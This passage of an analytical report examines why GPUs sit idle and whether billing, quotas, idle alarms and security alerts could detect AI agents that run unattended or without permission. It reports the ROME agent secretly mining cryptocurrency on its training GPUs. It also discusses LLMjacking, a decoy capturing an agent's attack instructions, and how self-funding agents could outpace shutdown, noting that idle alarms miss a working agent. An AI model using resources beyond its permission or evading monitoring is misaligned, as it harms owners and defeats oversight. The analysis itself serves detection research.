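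The same split affects ordinary servers. Cast AI says teams request more CPU and memory than they need so that their programs won't slow down or crash. People seldom review the requests afterwards, and other teams copy them into new projects. Cast AI's measure of excess CPU capacity, the gap between what companies provide and what their programs request, rose from 40% to 69% in a year. Separate budgets therefore help explain why hardware of every kind is idle, but they don't explain a difference between GPUs and CPUs.

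### Do queues and sensors help?

People waiting for a GPU have a reason to look for idle ones, but they can usually see only that another job holds a GPU, not whether the job is using it. Ray says teams complain of waiting for GPUs when their own company has spare ones they don't know about. Princeton's cluster also had long queues and low GPU use.

Many company GPUs have no queue, because each belongs to a single service. If such a GPU is idle, no other user is waiting for it, so nobody complains.

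Sensors make GPUs little easier to monitor than ordinary servers, since operating systems have long reported CPU and memory use. Cast AI collected CPU, memory and GPU figures from its customers' clusters, so GPU readings were available even where, according to Gil, almost nobody had realized how low they were. Cast AI has published CPU and memory figures for three years but added GPUs only in 2026.

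Companies also don't always act on the readings. A press release reposted by the radio station AM 590 The Answer describes a survey of large companies by ClearML, which sells GPU management software. In the survey, 35% ranked higher GPU and computing utilization as their top priority for the next 12 to 18 months, while 44% either assigned work to GPUs by hand or had no particular strategy for managing GPU utilization. The 44% combines two different groups, since an administrator who assigns every job by hand may know the cluster's GPUs better than anyone.

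The best evidence that GPUs are watched more closely than ordinary servers comes from research clusters. Several universities wrote their idle-job rules specifically for GPUs, and software enforces those rules within hours. The companies in Cast AI's sample don't fit this pattern, since their GPUs could evidently stay idle for most of the day.

### Scarcity and subletting

Cast AI concedes that hoarding GPUs makes sense when deliveries take a long time, but says it worsens the shortage and raises prices. In January 2026, Amazon raised the price of reserving H200s by 15%, which Cast AI calls the first such increase since Amazon began renting out servers in 2006.

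By the end of the year, the shortage was less clear. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a surplus that had appeared within a few weeks. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* followed on 3 December. It reported that brokers, who arrange deals between buyers and sellers of GPUs, suspected some AI developers had committed to too many servers.

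McKay (2026) reports in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* that, according to one broker, a well-known AI startup had begun reselling spare computing power. The startup was earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business, so it wasn't a failing company selling its assets. Another broker expected AI companies to rent out their GPUs whenever they weren't training new models.

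McKay reports that rates for contracts of several years have fallen considerably, while three indexes of GPU rental prices have held fairly steady. Those indexes rely largely on specialist cloud companies, not on the much larger providers that dominate demand. The difference may be because buyers still need GPUs today but expect them to be cheaper later. It may also be that there are enough GPUs overall, but too many are held by companies that don't need them.

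Ordinary hardware may be scarce too. In *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages* (Stevens, 2026), Gilad Elyashar of ScaleOps, another company that sells software for managing cloud resources, said that the shortage had spread to CPUs and memory while capacity that companies had paid for sat idle. If he is right, owners now have similar reasons to hoard GPUs and ordinary hardware.

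Subletting also weakens the argument that owners have no reason to watch GPUs they have already paid for. Suppose a company has reserved 100 GPUs for a year at $3 an hour each and needs only 60. The other 40 cost it $2,880 a day whether or not it uses them. Finding out that they are idle saves nothing if the company can't cancel, resell or sublet them, but it is worth up to $1,920 a day if the company can sublet them for $2 an hour each.

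A company that sublets its servers must have noticed that it doesn't need them, so these deals are evidence that some developers track both cost and use. They don't show how common such tracking is, because unneeded servers that nobody has noticed never reach a broker, and McKay gives no total for the companies or GPUs involved.

### Knowing what the program is doing

A company that sublets its rented GPUs may know less about how they are used. It can see that the GPUs are busy, but it may have no access to the programs its tenant runs.

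Companies don't always know what they are running for themselves, either. In VentureBeat's September survey, 27% of respondents didn't know or weren't sure which of their models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Most organizations that ran open-weight models couldn't say whether any of them came from a Chinese laboratory. The respondents may have been the wrong people to ask, since an engineer at the same company might have known.

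Bills and utilization readings don't show whether a machine is doing useful work. Ant Group could measure the cost and activity of 3,000 GPUs that received no traffic, but only the records of incoming requests showed that nobody was using their models. Operators of ordinary servers have the same problem, because a CPU reading doesn't distinguish a useful program from a backup of data that nobody needs.

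### Six months, two weeks or one session

Studies of GPUs look at much shorter periods than studies of ordinary servers. An ordinary server commonly counts as comatose if it has run for about six months without doing useful work. Shi and colleagues followed Ant Group's services for two separate weeks, and Carver and colleagues checked whether Adobe's users ran anything on their GPUs during a single notebook session.

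A shorter window makes more machines look unused. Suppose a machine does one brief piece of work at regular intervals. If G is the gap between two pieces of work and W is the length of the observation window, the chance that a randomly timed window contains no work is:

chance of looking unused = (G − W) ÷ G

This applies when the gap is longer than the window. Otherwise the chance is zero. For four hypothetical machines, the formula gives:

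| The machine works once every | 8-hour session | Two weeks | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 days | 99% | 53% | 0% |
| 90 days | 99.6% | 84% | 0% |
| 365 days | 99.9% | 96% | 50% |

A machine used only to produce a monthly report would be counted as unused in more than half of two-week observation periods, but never in a six-month one. If a study of GPUs finds a larger share of unused machines than a study of ordinary servers, the different observation periods could fully explain the gap.

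It is just as unsafe to conclude that operators notice idle GPUs within hours and idle servers only after six months, because six months is a threshold analysts use to decide which servers to count. Some owners may have noticed an idle server in its first week and decided to keep it. The two weeks at Ant Group are likewise only the period the researchers chose to examine.

The results from Ant Group and Adobe can't show how many GPUs would fail a six-month test. Alibaba's six-month trace may be long enough for an approximate version, in which an analyst would count the jobs that held their GPUs for the entire period and never computed anything. That count would still miss GPUs that sat idle through a series of different jobs.

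### What a fair comparison would measure

A better measure is the time between a machine's last useful work and when someone reassigns it or switches it off. To compare GPUs with ordinary servers, researchers would need this figure for both kinds of machine in the same organizations, using the same definition of useful work. That definition would include answering a customer's request, for example, but not responding to a health check.

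The total combines the time taken to notice an idle GPU with the time taken to release it. If a GPU finishes its work on Monday, an administrator notices on Wednesday and the owner gives it up the following Monday, the first delay is two days and the second is five. Only the first shows how closely the GPU was watched. A long second delay may reflect hoarding, a reserve for emergencies or a slow approval process.

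Researchers would also have to include machines that are still idle when the study ends. Suppose an operator reclaims one machine after two days and another after four, while a third is still idle after 60 days. The average for the two reclaimed machines is three days, which makes the operator look attentive because it omits the third. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use survival analysis, which counts each patient for as long as the study followed them, and the same methods would work for idle machines.

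Measuring only how long a GPU sits idle would understate the money lost. If an eight-GPU server costs $24 an hour and its operator reclaims it after a week, the idle time costs $4,032. An idle ordinary server at $1 an hour costs only slightly more, about $4,380, if the operator takes six months to reclaim it, which is 26 times as long.

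## What would GPU monitoring notice about an AI agent left running?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a step, carries it out through other software, such as a web browser, and uses the result to choose the next step. Like a notebook session, an agent can keep running after it is no longer needed. Its owner may have forgotten it, or it may be using hardware without permission. Who could notice it depends mainly on where its model runs, because the model does most of the agent's GPU computing.

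### Where the model runs

Many agents call a commercial model over the internet. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems outside human control, explains that such an agent's own program can run on an ordinary laptop. The model runs on the provider's GPUs, which also serve other customers. The agent holds no GPU of its own, so idle-job rules don't apply to it.

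The main signal in this case is the customer's bill. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could generate 5 million output tokens a day, at a cost of about $75, or $2,250 over 30 days. A quota on the account could stop the agent sooner. If the agent stops sending requests, the charges stop and it no longer uses a GPU.

An agent can also use an open-weight model on a rented GPU, in which case the rent is due whether or not the agent is working. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives an average list price of $8 an hour, or $192 a day, for one 80-gigabyte H100 at the three major cloud providers in September 2026.

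Larger models need several GPUs. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), a report on AI agents that could carry out cyberattacks without human help, lists the file sizes of open-weight models. A Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters is about 65 gigabytes, which fits on one H100 with a little room to spare. One with 480 billion parameters is about 964 gigabytes and needs at least 13 H100s, which would cost about $2,500 a day.

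A shared cluster may not send invoices, but its scheduler records who holds each GPU. Quotas and time limits apply even to busy jobs, and an ownership check like Boston University's ends processes that have no assigned GPU. But if a current user starts an agent within their quota and then forgets it, the agent breaks none of these rules until it reaches its time limit.

The table shows which signals could register an agent in each case:

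| Where the model runs | Agent still working | Agent has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial provider's GPUs | Bill, usage quota | None, but the agent holds no GPU |
| Rented GPU | Rental bill | Rental bill, and an idle alarm if the customer has set one |
| Shared cluster | Quota, time limit, ownership check | The same, and an idle alarm if the cluster has one |

The agent could trigger a security alert in any of the three cases, because these alerts depend on what it does, such as which computers it contacts, and not on how busy its GPU is.

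People outside the organisation can see much less. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that monitoring traffic to the companies that run large models is "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But ordinary software sends a lot of this traffic too, so the researchers don't consider its volume a reliable signal by itself. They expect a model that runs entirely on its operator's own hardware to leave almost no external traces. An agent on rented or shared GPUs is easier to trace, because a cloud provider or cluster administrator has a record of the customer or user.

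### Idle alarms and working agents

Idle alarms detect inactivity, so they are better at catching an agent that has stopped than one that is still producing text. Suppose an agent generates text for 20 seconds, waits 40 seconds for a program to finish, and repeats this all day. Its GPU is idle two thirds of the time but never for more than 40 seconds in a row, so a rule that ends jobs after an hour of continuous inactivity would not stop it. If the agent crashes at midnight and leaves its model loaded, the same rule could end the job at about 1 a.m.

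Measuring the working agent's output would give a different result. *From Hype to ROI* assumes that an H100 can process 3,000 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model, or about 259 million a day. An agent that writes 5 million tokens a day would use about 2% of that capacity, or about 10% if it also read four tokens for every one it wrote, as in the paper's example. Ordinary GPU utilization is an upper bound on real use and could be much higher than either figure.

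An operator who compared token output with capacity might therefore find an underused GPU that an idle alarm would miss. But records from Alibaba and Ant Group show that many legitimate services are just as lightly used. Low output is a reason to ask the owner what the program is for, but it is weak evidence that an agent is running it.

### Mining during ROME's training

The clearest account of an agent using GPUs without permission comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team linked to Alibaba. The team trained ROME, a model for agents, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The agent could call software tools and run code while it worked.

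Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code.

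The team concluded that the agent had used some of the GPU capacity Alibaba provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency, although none of its tasks involved mining. The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) might give readers the mistaken impression that the agent had found GPUs of its own.

GPU monitoring would probably have been a poor way to discover the mining. The servers had a legitimate owner and an approved purpose, and mining keeps a GPU busy, so neither an ownership check nor an idle alarm would have caught it. According to the team, the mining raised operating costs, so a bill or a drop in training speed might eventually have prompted questions, but the firewall alert came first. *Let It Flow* doesn't give the number of GPUs, the cost or how long the mining lasted.

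### Hijacked models and forgotten jobs

In other cases, people have used someone else's AI models without permission, which security companies call *LLMjacking*. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that such attacks have cost victims hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud bills. At $75 a day, a single agent would take more than seven years to run up $200,000, so losses of that size suggest much heavier use. Business Standard (2026) describes another incident in which the victim might have had to pay for every successful request, but the final bill was unknown.

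Sometimes the first sign of an intrusion is traces in a cloud project rather than a bill. Blackpanda, a security company that sells intrusion investigations, says this happened at a logistics group in Singapore. Its investigators checked the access logs for all of the group's hundreds of projects and found activity in four. They also discovered that the stolen credential had been for sale on a criminal marketplace a month earlier, in May 2026, without the group's knowledge.

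In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec used a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service to detect an agent. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that the agent's operators sent the decoy their full instructions, which were for the model to carry out attacks for up to 100,000 steps without asking for human approval. A second request a day later contained a script for installing mining software. The decoy recorded both requests without running them.

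Symantec's evidence shows that someone had built an agent to run on other people's models, but not how long such an agent can run in practice before a model's owner notices.

The table lists these cases beside three examples of idle GPUs from the cluster studies. People may have left some of those GPUs idle on purpose rather than forgotten them.

| Case | What registered it | Known duration |
|---|---|---|
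| ROME's mining | Firewall alerts | Not reported, but alerts recurred over several training runs |
| Logistics group in Singapore | Traces in one cloud project | Credential on sale a month earlier |
| Agent that contacted Symantec's decoy | The decoy's request log | None, because the decoy ran nothing |
| One debugging session on CloudBrain-I | Eight-hour time limit | About five hours after the user's last work |
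| 44 Princeton jobs that never used their GPUs | Researchers' later analysis | More than eight hours each |
| About 750 Ant Group services without traffic | Records of incoming requests | At least the two separate weeks studied |

Of the six cases, security evidence revealed the three unauthorized ones, and idle alarms revealed none. Idle alarms can still be useful. Software at several universities routinely ends idle jobs without anyone publishing a case study of each one, while security companies have a commercial reason to publish the intrusions they find.

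### What data about people's jobs suggest

The studies of idle GPUs in earlier sections measured jobs that people started, so any estimate of how long an agent would last on a GPU is an inference from human behaviour.

Strict time limits are the easiest rules to apply to agents, because they don't depend on what a program is doing. Under the limits on CloudBrain-I, the MIT SuperCloud and Berzelius, an agent, like a person, would lose its GPU after eight hours to three days.

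Some of Ant Group's services kept running without traffic, which suggests that a model could stay up much longer where no time limit applies. If an agent's model ran as one of these services and the agent stopped working, the model's GPU might stay reserved just as long. But Ant Group may have kept those services running on purpose, and its operators might treat an agent differently.

Estimates based on sessions that people forgot could be too short or too long for how long an agent would be left running. Many forgotten sessions are idle, so an idle rule can end them, but it would not stop an agent that is still working. A working agent could also be noticed sooner than an idle notebook, because it may send messages, change files or add to a bill.

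### Access to GPUs as a constraint

Some researchers are concerned about agents that could pay for their own computing. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that today's agents usually depend on computing power that a person provides. An agent becomes self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers its costs:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

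Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model whose developer reports an operating cost of about $1 an hour in some configurations. The next table compares the $200 with a week of continuous model use at the prices mentioned so far:

| Way of running the model | Cost per week |
|---|---|
| Model at $1 an hour | $168 |
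| Commercial model, 5 million output tokens a day | $525 |
| One rented H100 at $8 an hour | $1,344 |
| Eight rented H100s at $8 an hour | $10,752 |

Only the cheapest option costs less than $200, and it leaves $32 for every other expense. The comparison is rough because the blog agent may have used another model and may not have run all week, and the only source for its earnings figure is a LinkedIn post. Several agents could share an H100, which would lower the cost of each.

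The argument that GPUs are a serious barrier rests on this dependence and on how much hardware an agent needs. Without computing power to run its model, an agent would be "dormant code", according to *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that the most capable models need at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and some designs 72 or more. A software engineer they interviewed considered models that run on hardware costing less than $5,000 "really not that smart". *Root Cause*, a sceptical essay, argues that people who warn of uncontrolled replication rarely examine its economics.

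Companies that sell computing power can also refuse an agent or shut it down. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* cites a study in which many agents could navigate cloud providers' websites but struggled with identity checks and other security measures. Large, long-term contracts require a vetted business and a credit check. Once an agent has an account, a sudden rise in the account's usage could trigger the provider's automatic alarms.

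The strongest argument on the other side comes from Qu and colleagues, who accept that cloud companies and governments can make self-sustaining agents rarer but conclude that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". An agent only has to earn enough in one narrow kind of work, perhaps intermittently, without competing with a large AI company, and computing costs are falling. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* also predicts that future agents could obtain computing power in several ways, including theft.

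According to Qu and colleagues, money alone would not keep an agent running, because a provider can shut down its server. A group of copies would survive only if new ones started faster than people shut down existing ones. If providers removed each copy after ten days on average, each would have to start more than one successor in that time. How quickly people notice and act therefore matters as much as the price of a GPU. The idle-GPU studies don't measure this, even for human users' jobs.

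Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods is limited. They cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Agents have improved since then, so that result is a weak guide to what they could earn now.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are considering different numbers of GPUs. Sixteen GPUs would be about 0.01% of Alibaba's ASI cluster, too few to affect its average utilization, although the scheduler would still record who held them. Renting 16 H100s at $8 an hour each would cost about $92,000 every 30 days. Renting 1,000 would cost about $5.8 million, which an agent would have to earn or someone else would have to pay.
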